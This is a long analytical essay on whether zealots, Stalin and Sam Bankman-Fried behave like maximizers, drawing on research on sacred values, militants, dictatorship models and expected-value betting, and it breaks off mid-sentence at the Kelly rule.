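Nearly all the athletes in the Canadian survey refused, even hypothetically, to give up their lives for a gold medal, but some militants do die for their cause. In the first battle of the offensive to retake Mosul, about 90 fighters from Islamic State (ISIS), a jihadist group that then ruled much of northern Iraq, fought several hundred opponents for the village of Kudilah. *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports that more than half of the ISIS fighters died, more than a dozen of them in suicide attacks.

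The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologists Jeremy Ginges and Ángel Gómez, who have studied militants in several wars, call people who give up everything for one end "devoted actors." They think such people are mostly not maximizing, even though they look like the closest human match to a maximizer.

### Sacred values and fused identities

*The Devoted Actor* (Atran, 2016) describes devoted actors as people who do what seems to be their duty and pay little attention to the likely risks and rewards. They hold a sacred value, meaning one they refuse to trade for money or comfort. They also feel that they and their group are one, which psychologists call identity fusion. To measure it, researchers show people pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees, with a small circle for themselves and a larger one for the group. Those who pick the pair with the small circle wholly inside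 the large one count as fused.

A sacred value can be secular, such as democracy or a Kurdish homeland, and it can be new. In one set of experiments, 11 to 13% of Iranian participants treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred, although it had little history, because they had come to connect it with Islam and the nation.

Several of the team's surveys suggest that people stop weighing costs and benefits once violence or sacred duty is involved. Ginges and Atran asked people in the United States and Nigeria how many of 100 hostages a rescue plan had to save before they would support it. People wanted a diplomatic plan to save most of the hostages, but would support a military plan that saved only one. In a survey of 650 Israeli settlers, willingness to picket or block roads against an evacuation depended on whether the settlers expected it to work, but willingness to use violence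 depended on whether they thought it right. In another survey, Palestinians disapproved more of delaying a suicide attack to save the bomber's whole family from retaliation than of delaying it to look after his sick father, although weighing the lives at stake would lead to the opposite judgment.

### Offering money for what is sacred

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises they were asked about, but some also said their people should never accept them, however great the benefit. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

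Each person then reacted to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, which the researchers assigned at random. One version contained only the painful compromise. Another added a material benefit. The last added a symbolic concession by the other side, designed to bring no material gain. These are three of the six sets of deals:

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
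|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

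Adding a benefit to the compromise softened opposition among people who merely disliked it, but made moral absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists, cutting the odds of intense anger among students by about half and the odds of strong support for violence among settlers by three quarters. People rated the deal's chances of success about the same with or without the concession, so it did not work by making peace seem more likely.

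These were answers to imaginary deals, and a leader with a real offer might weigh it differently. But the leaders Atran's team interviewed reacted in much the same way. When the interviewers added American aid to a proposed deal, Mousa Abu Marzook, then deputy chairman of Hamas, grew angry and said, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He considered an Israeli apology for 1948, when many Palestinians lost their homes, important but only a beginning.

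Some psychologists call such values "pseudo-sacred" because American students who claim to hold them will trade them away in hypothetical cases, for example to save many lives. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, replies that people in real wars have died for sacred values and sacrificed their families for them. This is good evidence that the commitment is more than talk, but it doesn't show that people would never compromise on these values. The 2007 experiment suggests that they would if the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

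### Fighters in Iraq

In February and March 2016, Gómez and Atran's team tested 56 men at the front who had fought ISIS at Kudilah: 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of Iraq's Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. The team had also interviewed captured ISIS fighters and members of the PKK, a Kurdish guerrilla organization, but too few for statistical analysis. The statistics therefore describe men who risked their lives against ISIS and are weaker evidence about ISIS itself.

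Each man saw three overlapping circles on a screen, representing himself, a group he was fused with and a value he held sacred. The group and the value then moved apart, and he had to drag his own circle to one of them. More than 90% of the men were fused with their families, yet 59% chose at least one value over their family. When 545 people in Spain did a similar exercise online, more than 77% chose the family.

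The researchers also asked the fighters which of five things they would do for their values: die, let their families suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. On average the men accepted about two. Those who had put a value above their families accepted more, as did those who thought their own side had greater "spiritual formidability" (courage and strength of belief) than ISIS. Their view of which side had more men and weapons made no reliable difference.

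With 56 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of weapons. It also can't separate cause from effect. The men with battle wounds were readier to make sacrifices, and the researchers take this as a sign that the answers match behaviour, but being wounded for a cause may also make a man more attached to it. A later project by Gómez (2023) covered nearly 12,000 people in nine countries, including imprisoned jihadists, American soldiers and Ukrainians before and during the current war. It again linked the will to fight to fusion and perceived spiritual strength, and also to trust.

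It remains unclear whether fighters die mainly for their values or for each other. Atran wrote in 2010 that people almost never kill and die only for a cause. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) found that Libyan rebels could feel closer to their comrades than to their own kin, but they did not ask the rebels about values. The choices made at Kudilah suggest that people can also put an abstract idea above their closest ties, at least when asked to choose.

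### Brain scans in Barcelona

Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, looked for signs of this way of choosing in the brain. They interviewed 146 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community and selected 45 who endorsed jihad, approved of violence against civilians and said they would promote or use violence themselves. Thirty of them, all supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, the organization behind the 2008 attack on Mumbai, agreed to a brain scan.

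In the scanner, the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes, from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 6.6 for causes they held sacred and 3.8 for the others. When answering about sacred causes, they also responded faster and showed less activity in areas at the front and side of the brain that other studies associate with weighing costs. This pattern fits the idea that they were applying a rule they already held instead of working out an answer.

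The scan results also fit other explanations. A man who has repeated a slogan for years will also answer quickly and without much thought, so the scans do not rule out posturing, although the researchers believe they do. The brain areas involved do many jobs besides weighing the drawbacks of a choice. The researchers had no comparison group of less radical men because they wanted to compare two kinds of value within the same people. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study in the same city, surveyed 535 young Muslim men and scanned 38 who seemed open to recruitment. It found that part of the inferior frontal gyrus, a region linked to retrieving rules, was more active for sacred values. In the later study, activity in the same gyrus was lower for them. The tasks differed, but two small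 studies with opposite results for one region are a weak basis for saying how zealots think.

After the first round of ratings, the researchers showed the men what they claimed was the average opinion of Pakistanis in Barcelona. For some causes, they set it two points below the man's own answer. When the men rated the causes again, their willingness to fight and die had fallen as much for sacred causes as for others, but the sacred causes were almost as sacred to them as before. The team reached 18 of the men six months later, and nearly all the values that had been sacred to them still were.

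### The need to matter

The psychologist Kruglanski, who speaks of motivational imbalance, and his colleagues argue in *The Making of Violent Extremists* (Kruglanski, Jasko et al., 2018) that the dominant need behind violent extremism is the need to matter and to have a meaningful life. In their account, a person who feels humiliated or useless encounters a narrative in which fighting for a group earns significance. Friends or relatives who believe the narrative make violence seem normal and right.

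On this account, the cause could be a means of gaining significance, and a person might drop it if he found another. A devoted actor in Atran's sense could not drop it, because the cause is part of who he is. The two theories have become more similar, however. Atran now also describes the will to fight as a quest for significance, though he means the significance of the whole group and its values.

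The best-known test of Kruglanski's view comes from Sri Lanka. The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate Tamil state for 26 years and used suicide bombers extensively. After the army defeated them in 2009, the government sent more than 11,000 former members to rehabilitation centres, where they learned trades, took classes and received counselling. David Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues (2018) surveyed detainees at the start and a year later. Those who had the full programme, which offered other ways to earn respect, became less extreme than those who had a minimal version. After release, former Tigers expressed less extreme views than other Tamils in their communities.

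Both groups of detainees had lost the war, so defeat alone can't explain the difference between them. But the researchers did not randomly assign detainees to the full programme, and people in custody have good reason to give the answers their guards would like. The Tigers had also forced many people to join, especially near the end of the war, and a conscript who learns carpentry and goes home may never have been a zealot. The study is better evidence that former fighters respond to a respectable future than that a programme can end devotion to a cause.

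### Fanaticism on a larger scale

Devoted actors include people many readers admire, such as the Kurds at Kudilah. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, covers a narrower group. It identifies fanatics by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanatical ideologies as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including the Second World War and the Taiping Rebellion in China. Althaus and his co-authors are concerned partly because very powerful AI might one day let fanatics impose their goals permanently.

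In the discussion under the essay, an Indonesian sociologist objected that calm and respectable ideas can be just as deadly, and pointed to the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged in the name of freedom. Defenders of the essay replied that fanatical anti-communism drove those killings, and that they betrayed liberal principles. Others found this too convenient, since Marxists say the same of communist crimes. That complaint is fair, because if every atrocity committed by a moderate state counts as a lapse into fanaticism, history can't show whether moderation is safer. The reply that liberal states have courts, elections and a free press to expose their own crimes is stronger, because observers can check it.

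Another objection was that the list includes only deliberate mass killing, which makes ideology look more important than it is. Althaus's side replied that rulers can also kill deliberately for land or plunder, and that two of the ten cases were not fanatical. Adding famines would bring in several under British colonial rule. A different reader thought beliefs were the wrong target, because Hitler, Stalin and Mao could do what they did only after destroying every institution that might have stopped them. Another warned that longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, could produce its own fanatics, since almost any crime looks small beside a nearly infinite good. The essay had already acknowledged much the same risk.

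### Obeying a rule and maximizing a quantity

Ben, the imaginary pianist who never tires of the piano, stops playing as soon as an hour with friends becomes worth more to him. A person with a sacred value won't give it up, whatever he is offered in return. This rule can leave him with less of what he cares about, though at first he seems a purer maximizer than Ben.

Suppose two people each control 100 hectares of land they consider holy, and a neighbour repeatedly offers two hectares of equally holy land for one of theirs. Someone who wants as much holy land as possible accepts every time, and after 50 swaps has 150 hectares. Someone whose rule is never to give up holy land refuses every time and still has 100. Only the first is a maximizer, but both are equally devoted, so a neighbour who knew only that they were fanatical about land would misjudge how one of them would respond to the offer.

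The absolutists in the peace-deal experiment seem to resemble the second person. A maximizer could refuse any amount of money if he ranked land first and used money only to choose between deals with equal amounts of land. But he would not like a deal less because someone had added $1 billion to it, as the absolutists did. They also softened when the other side gave up something that brought them no land or money. Shah argues that any behaviour maximizes something, so one could still call the absolutists maximizers by adding insults and apologies to the list of things they value, but then the idea no longer predicts what they will do.

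People who put one cause above everything else can still reason well about how to serve it. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed proposed to Osama bin Laden in 1996 that hijackers crash airliners into American buildings, and al-Qaeda spent years choosing the men, training pilots and moving money before the attacks of September 2001. Most of al-Qaeda's early leaders were educated men, many of them engineers or doctors, who had shown that they could work for distant rewards. They thought carefully about everything except whether to pursue the cause, and they planned far better than Dave or the gamblers.

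These militants also accept means that almost nobody else would, though not necessarily all means. The average fighter at Kudilah rejected three of the five acts on the list. Sacred rules can forbid acts as well as require them, so a militant who will blow himself up may refuse to drink alcohol or break an oath, even when breaking the rule would help him.

Whether a militant ever has enough depends on the rule he follows. "Never give up this land" requires nothing more while nobody threatens the land, and many of the Kurds' values were of this kind. "Bring the whole world under God's law" has no stopping point short of that. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that a pure conqueror is less dangerous than a fanatic because he would be open to trade. That is true when he can get more by trading than by fighting. A conqueror strong enough to take everything has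 no reason to make a deal, while a fanatic whose rule only protects something may leave his neighbours alone.

### Why most sympathizers never act, and when militants leave

Far more people support violence than commit it. Of the 146 men interviewed in Barcelona, 51 said they would fight and die on their own for jihad, and 27 said they would join a militant group, but telling an interviewer so requires no sacrifice. In a review of the field, Ginges and Atran write that perhaps the greatest challenge is to understand how a sacred cause moves a "usually small" part of a population to violence. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) recommend treating radical opinions and radical actions separately, because most people with radical opinions never take radical action, and some who do never held strong opinions.

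Friends seem to account for much of why some believers join and others don't. Atran reports that about three in four people who join the jihad do so with friends, and about one in five through family. Often one or two members of a football team or a group of flatmates come to believe completely, and the others follow them. Someone with the same beliefs whose friends don't share them has nobody to leave with. Personal failure may matter too. Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski (2017) compared about 1,500 Americans with extremist views, and found that those who had used violence were more likely to have suffered setbacks at work or in relationships, and to have had radical friends. Records of violent people are usually fuller, which may partly explain why researchers found more setbacks in their lives.

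Hamid and colleagues note that former extremists more often lose the motivation to defend their beliefs than the beliefs themselves, which matches the effect of the false ratings on the men in the scanner. Prison alone may not change the beliefs or the motivation. Atran describes jihadists in 35 Spanish prisons who were still fused with their group and its values.

Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) studied 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been in terrorist groups. The former members more often said they left because of problems in the group, such as its tactics, its leaders or exhaustion, than because a job or family outside attracted them. Cocaine users in the voucher studies, by contrast, stopped because someone offered them something better. People who publish memoirs may prefer to blame the group rather than admit that they were afraid or wanted a quiet life.

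Rewards from outside can work, however. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman (2001) reported how the Palestine Liberation Organization disbanded Black September, the unit that had killed Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics. Its leaders introduced the men to young women and gave each man who married $3,000, a flat and a job, with a further $5,000 if the couple had a baby within a year. Later they tested the men by offering them trips abroad on legitimate business. The men refused because they feared being arrested and losing their families. Hoffman heard the story from a single Palestinian officer, whom he did not name, so it may be exaggerated. If it is accurate, the rewards worked because the men did not have to give up anything they held sacred. Their own leaders had told them that the fighting was over, and they could marry without abandoning the Palestinian cause.

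## Stalin's pursuit of power

The militants in Iraq and Palestine mostly served causes that other people led. Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in 1953, led one, and many of the people he killed believed in it as firmly as anyone. His former secretary Boris Bazhanov, who fled to the West, wrote that Stalin had "only one passion, absolute and devouring: lust for power." Other people who knew the record well have concluded that he wanted power for the sake of communism, and it can be hard to tell the two motives apart from outside.

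### How he rose

Stalin was born in 1878 to a poor family in Georgia, then part of the Russian Empire. In Meduza's *Bolshevik politics was warfare* (2023), the historian Ronald Suny describes a religious boy who wrote well-regarded romantic poems and went to a seminary because his mother wanted him to. He picked up Marxism there from other students. He spent most of the years from 1901 to 1917 in hiding, prison or exile, until the revolution brought his party, the Bolsheviks, to power.

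In 1922 Stalin became the party's General Secretary, a job that his better-known colleagues considered dull. His office assigned thousands of officials to posts each year. Local party secretaries influenced who went to the party congress, the congress elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee chose the Politburo (the small group that governed) and the General Secretary. A General Secretary who placed the local secretaries could therefore influence his own re-election. The historian James Harris doubts that Stalin's overworked staff could build a personal following this way. He argues that local secretaries supported Stalin mainly because he protected them from challengers in their own regions.

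The dying Lenin, in notes that most historians accept as his, advised the party to remove Stalin as general secretary. The leaders kept him, partly because Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev feared Leon Trotsky more. Stalin sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky in 1923 and 1924. He then joined Nikolai Bukharin, who favoured letting peasants farm and trade privately, and by the end of 1927 the two had driven Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev out of the party. In 1928 and 1929 Stalin turned on Bukharin. Each time, he had a majority because the people he would attack next still supported him.

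In November 1929 the Central Committee endorsed collectivization, which forced peasants to give up their land and animals to collective farms. Peasants resisted, and *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) cites secret-police records of 13,754 mass demonstrations in 1930 alone, with about 2.5 million participants. Stalin retreated for a few months that spring, then resumed collectivization. The famine that followed in 1932 and 1933 killed at least five million people.

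After an assassin shot the Leningrad party leader Sergei Kirov in December 1934, Stalin used the murder to justify destroying his defeated rivals. Courts sentenced Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin to death in public trials between 1936 and 1938. Police also arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress, according to a 1956 account by Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev. In July 1937 Stalin extended the killing to ordinary citizens. The secret police, then called the NKVD, had shot about 687,000 people by November 1938, when Stalin ended the campaign with a single decree.

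### Power for itself or for the cause

Robert Conquest, whose book *The Great Terror* (1968) shaped Western views of the period, thought Stalin subordinated everything else to strengthening his own position. Stalin's changes of policy fit this reading. He defended private farming while he needed Bukharin's support, then adopted a harsher version of the rapid industrialization programme that Trotsky's side had proposed. He signed a pact with Hitler in 1939, after years of denouncing fascism. He also had a large share of the people who had devoted their lives to building communism killed.

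The historian Stephen Kotkin sees Stalin as a convinced Marxist. Kotkin says in Open's *Stalin was a man of surpassing intelligence and willpower* that he drew on many formerly secret documents for *Paradoxes of Power* (2014), the first volume of his Stalin biography. He finds that Soviet leaders used the same Marxist language in private as in public. If they had seen doctrine as a tool for fooling the masses, they would presumably have dropped it among themselves. This is probably the best evidence for his view, though officials who might denounce one another had reason to use that language in private too.

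Kotkin also emphasizes collectivization. By 1928 Stalin was already the most powerful man in the country, and many of his colleagues thought forcing tens of millions of households into collective farms was impossible or mad. A man who cared only about keeping his position could have left the peasants alone. Kotkin believes forced collectivization would almost certainly not have happened if Stalin had died then. Kotkin's critics can reply that Stalin thought private farmers could starve the cities by holding back grain, in which case collectivization protected his power too.

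Stalin's early life supports Kotkin more clearly. In 1901, a young man who wanted power for himself would hardly have joined a tiny illegal party whose members usually ended up in Siberia. But a person who first wants power for a cause can come to want it for its own sake, much as losing weight can become an end in itself in anorexia. Stalin's commitment in 1901 is therefore weak evidence of his motives in 1937.

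Most of what Stalin did doesn't show whether he was a believer or a pure power-seeker, because either would have done it. Suppose an observer considers the two equally likely, and that either would have removed Bukharin with a probability of 95%. Bukharin's fall then leaves the odds even, as would the fall of a hundred more rivals whom both were equally likely to remove. If a believer was three times as likely as a power-seeker to collectivize the farms, collectivization raises the probability that Stalin was a believer to 75%. If the threat of a grain shortage reduces that ratio to one and a half, the probability is 60%.

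Stalin's motives are easiest to judge where the interests of communism conflicted with his own power. He offered to resign several times in the 1920s, but this is weak evidence that he put communism first, because he could expect his colleagues to refuse. His last years provide better evidence. A ruler who wanted communism to outlive him would have prepared a successor. Stalin was in his seventies and in poor health, but he named none, and in October 1952 he attacked Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, two of the most likely candidates, before the Central Committee. This evidence is not decisive, because an heir is also a rival, and a ruler who thought that only he could protect the revolution would have feared one. By then Stalin may no longer have distinguished between the revolution and himself, in which case the question of which he really wanted may have no answer.

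### A model of a dictator who kills innocent people

Psychiatrists have attributed the terror to paranoia, and some historians have stressed Stalin's violent upbringing. Gregory and colleagues instead asked whether a sane ruler who wanted to stay in office could have ordered it. They assume that a dictator falls once the share of enemies in the population exceeds some limit. He can reduce that share by killing or imprisoning people, but he doesn't know who his enemies are, so he relies on secret police, who label each person an enemy or not and are sometimes wrong. Because the limit applies to the whole country, the dictator doesn't need to consider whether any one suspect is probably guilty.

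Suppose there are 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are enemies, and the dictator is safe only if enemies make up no more than 5% of those who remain. The police label 90% of people correctly, so they suspect 90 of the 100 enemies and also 90 of the 900 loyal citizens. Half of the suspects are real enemies. If he eliminates m suspects, he removes m/2 enemies and leaves 1,000 − m people, so he needs

100 − 0.5m = 0.05 × (1,000 − m), which gives m ≈ 111.

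About 56 of the 111 are loyal. He knows this and does it anyway, because he cannot tell which ones they are. In general, the share of the population he eliminates is

m = (α − θ) / (s − θ), where s = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of enemies in the population, θ is the limit he can tolerate, ρ is the probability that the police label a person correctly, and s is the share of real enemies among the suspects. Changing the accuracy of the police or the security of the dictator changes the result a great deal:

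| Police accuracy | Enemies he can tolerate | People eliminated, of 1,000 | Loyal people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 53 | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | 111 | 56 |
| 80% | 5% | 194 | 134 |
| 90% | 8% | 48 | 24 |

A dictator who could tolerate 10% of people being enemies would kill nobody. The formula also obscures a limit to selective killing. If the police were right only 60% of the time, the dictator could kill all 420 people they suspected and still not be safe, because 40 of the 580 survivors would be enemies.

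The secret-police archives fit the model in some respects. In 1930 Stalin targeted the wealthier peasants, known as kulaks, whom officials could identify by their land and livestock. Moscow set a limit of 60,000 executions and camp sentences for those it considered most dangerous, and the police recorded 65,000. Moscow refused some regions' requests for more deportations, and complained when local officials punished poorer peasants by mistake. Police imprisoned or executed about a third of the people they arrested.

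In 1937 the enemies were supposedly hidden everywhere, including inside the party. Police imprisoned or executed 85% of those they arrested. The first order for the mass operations allowed 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison terms, and invited regional officials to ask for more. They did, and the operation ended with about 387,000 executions and 381,000 prison terms. Relatives sent prosecutors 50,000 to 60,000 complaints a month, to little effect. VoxEU's *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns* explains that officials had an incentive to kill because superiors judged them on whether they reached their limits, just as they judged factory managers on output.

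Stalin reportedly told the party that the hunt for hidden enemies would achieve its goal even if only 5% of the people killed were guilty. Gregory and colleagues cite this as a sign that he knowingly accepted the deaths of innocent people, which is the central claim of the published version of their study, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011). But in their model the rule helps him only if fewer than 5% of the whole population are enemies. If more than 5% are, the killings raise the share of enemies among the survivors, because they remove a larger proportion of loyal citizens than of enemies.

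The model explains less than it appears to. Gregory and colleagues have only three campaigns to compare, and they acknowledge that they can check whether the facts are consistent with the model but can't test it statistically. They also infer how many enemies Stalin saw partly from how he behaved. They say he controlled the army and the police more firmly in 1937 than in 1930, which should have meant fewer victims. There were more, and they attribute the increase to his growing list of enemies and his fear of war. The model also treats the number of enemies as fixed, although arresting a man can turn his family into enemies. Gregory and colleagues report that many survivors of the 1930 campaign were bitterly hostile by 1937.

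The model does not show that power was Stalin's final goal either, because it assumes that he wanted to stay in power. The dictator in the model also has a preferred policy, and he turns down elections when that policy is too far from what voters want. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the votes in the 1917 election and then shut down the assembly it produced. Someone who wanted only to hold office could have changed his programme to suit the voters.

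### Why such contests favour ruthless people

A politician who loses an election in a democracy may run again, but a dictatorship often has no accepted way to choose or remove a leader. The political scientist Svolik describes rulers who must both control the masses and share power with the elite around them. In his data on dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2008, about two thirds lost power by non-constitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. The median leader lasted about three and a half years, while Stalin lasted more than twenty.

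Svolik (2009), in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, models the struggle between a dictator and his colleagues. The dictator tries to take power from them a little at a time, and they can deter him by threatening a coup. Svolik calls the dictatorship contested while they can still make that threat, and established once the dictator has taken enough power that they no longer can. Stalin's rise fits this model well. In 1930 the Politburo still met regularly and sometimes overruled him, but by 1937 it had stopped holding formal meetings. Gill (2023), in *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders*, warns against overstating how unrestrained the two rulers were, and disputes the usual picture of colleagues who lived in constant fear of Stalin or Mao.

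A contest like this favors people willing to do what others won't. Rivals who would not break a promise to an ally, or arrest one, had fewer ways to win than Stalin did. It also favors the lucky. Suppose each grab for power carries a 10% risk of provoking a successful coup. Of 100 leaders who each make ten grabs, about 35 would survive them all, and historians may then credit the survivors with remarkable foresight. Stalin had at least one large piece of luck when Yakov Sverdlov, who had managed the party's personnel before him, died in 1919 at the age of 33.

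The same absence of rules can make a moderate person behave ruthlessly. *The Killing Game*, a paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, describes a winner who must decide whether to execute the rival he has beaten. Execution removes a threat but makes it more likely that whoever later defeats him will execute him too. A later model by Egorov and Sonin shows how repression and bad decisions can reinforce each other. Repression reduces the danger to the ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and they are less able to stop his mistakes. By 1938 Stalin could not have retired safely, whatever his reasons for wanting power.

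Dictators could be ruthless simply because ruthless people are more likely to gain power, just as top athletes could be single-minded because single-minded people are more likely to succeed in sport. Holding power may also change people. Researchers cannot separate these explanations by observing rulers alone, because people who badly want power are more likely to get it.

### Experiments that hand out power at random

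Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by giving people power in a game played for real money. According to Government Executive (2014), in the first experiment they randomly assigned students at a Swiss university to be leaders or followers. Leaders alone decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could either benefit the group or increase their own earnings while shrinking the total. The experimenters varied the number of followers and options each leader had.

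The first study had 478 participants. Leaders with more followers or more options behaved more corruptly. Because leaders were chosen at random, the difference can't come from corrupt people seeking out power. A second study of 240 people followed leaders' choices over time. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and high testosterone when the study began. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

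Other research suggests character matters more than this. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being a moral person was not an important part of how they saw themselves. If it was important, feeling powerful went with less selfishness. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, since honesty and moral identity are different traits.

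Laboratory experiments in which students divide small sums show that power can change behaviour within a short time. This makes it plausible that 30 years of power changed Stalin, but the experiments can't show how much it changed a man who signed death sentences. He may have been as ready to kill in 1925 as in 1937 but lacked the means. Gregory and colleagues judge that even in 1930 he was not strong enough to execute his opponents.

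### How close Stalin came to maximizing

Stalin put power, or the cause he identified with it, ahead of friendship, loyalty and other people's lives, and he expected others to do the same. Police arrested the wives of several of his closest associates, including Molotov's. Molotov at first refused to vote against her, then gave in and apologized. Stalin kept his own pleasures when they didn't compete with his goal. He read widely, gave long dinners and watched films. He usually took a long holiday in the south, but in 1937 he stayed in Moscow to supervise the mass killings of the Great Terror.

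Stalin never seemed to have enough power. He killed his rivals after he had defeated them, and when the terror had left him with no obvious challenger, he kept purging until he died. Another explanation is that he wanted safety and kept finding new threats to it. He would then resemble Bostrom's hypothetical machine, which never stops counting its 32 paperclips to make sure the number is right.

Stalin planned better than the heroin users or the gamblers, and at least as far ahead as al-Qaeda's leaders. He spent seven years building majorities before he had unchallenged control. It is less clear how much of this he foresaw, because he may have improvised his changes of alliance to deal with one danger at a time.

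Stalin accepted almost any means of pursuing power, and he stopped using a method mainly when it threatened his position, not because he thought it wrong. In the spring of 1930, he retreated from collectivization when peasant resistance threatened the harvest, and he resumed once the danger had passed.

The terror is the strongest reason to doubt that Stalin was good at maximizing anything. In 19 districts of one region in the Urals, officials had replaced 229 directors of farms, tractor stations and enterprises by early 1939, mostly by arresting them. Only seven of the directors in post when the mass operations began still had their jobs. Stalin also had three of the army's five marshals killed and dismissed tens of thousands of officers, some of whom he later had to recall. The Cato Institute's *Stalin died 60 years too late* notes that the country had little time to recover before Germany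 invaded in June 1941. After the first defeats, Stalin is said to have expected his Politburo colleagues to dismiss him.

If Stalin wanted a strong communist state, the terror was a disaster of his own making. If he wanted only to avoid being overthrown, killing capable generals made more sense, because an army is one of the few institutions that can remove a dictator. But he would also have lost power if he had lost the war, so the terror was a dangerous gamble even for that purpose. The terror is easiest to explain if he believed much of what his police told him about conspiracies. His officials had learned to tell him what he wanted to hear, and he had killed or frightened many of the people who might have corrected him.

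Stalin pursued power through exile, revolution, famine and invasion until a stroke killed him in March 1953. His colleagues had the secret-police chief Lavrenty Beria shot that December, but after that they largely stopped killing one another. In 1957 Khrushchev defeated Molotov and sent him to Mongolia as ambassador, and when Khrushchev's own colleagues overthrew him in 1964, they gave him a pension. These men had served under Stalin and professed the same doctrine, and several had signed death lists. But each had seen that a leader who executed his rivals would threaten all of them, and none was yet strong enough to do it without the others' support.

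## Sam Bankman-Fried and explicit expected-value maximization

Sam Bankman-Fried told interviewers that he wanted to do as much good as possible, whereas historians have to infer Stalin's goals from his actions. Bankman-Fried also said he would take any gamble with a better average result than the alternative, even if it would probably ruin him.

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working for a charity. MacAskill had helped to found effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and time can help others most. Bankman-Fried worked for the trading firm Jane Street, then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019. Investors valued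 FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, according to Exame's *Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). By the end of that year, FTX was bankrupt and police had arrested him.

### What he said about money and risk

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin flip that pays $10 or nothing has an expected value of $5, and a risk-neutral person would find the flip and a guaranteed $5 equally attractive. Few people are risk-neutral about large sums, because a second million dollars improves their lives less than the first.

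In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried argued that he should take bigger risks than those recommended by the Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets. He imagined having $100,000 and a single chance to make a bet that pays 10,000 times the stake but wins only 10% of the time. Under the Kelly rule, he should stake about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000. He wrote that the value of money to him was closer to linear, because he wanted to give it away and the world's problems were so large that each extra dollar would do nearly as much good as the one before.

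In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats, such as that people would not have settled the second planet anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

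Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral." By her account, reported in The Block's *Inside the trial*, he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. If heads made the world exactly twice as good, the flip would have the same expected value as leaving the world alone. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was testifying for the prosecution, so she had a reason to help its case. But the columnist Jason Willick pointed out that Bankman-Fried had made a version of the same argument in public the year before.

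### Double or nothing

Suppose a player starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it in every round. With probability 0.51 it doubles, and otherwise the player loses everything. The expected value after one round is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2%, and after ten rounds it is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But the player has nothing left unless they win all ten rounds, which would leave them with 1,024 units. The probability of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12% (1 in 840).

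If money has linear value, one more round is always worth 2% more than stopping. A player who reasons this way never stops and is almost certain to lose everything eventually, even though each decision was correct by his own standard.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a different rule in 1956. It sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds. If the player stakes a fraction f of his wealth, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The Kelly stake makes the average logarithm of wealth as large as possible:

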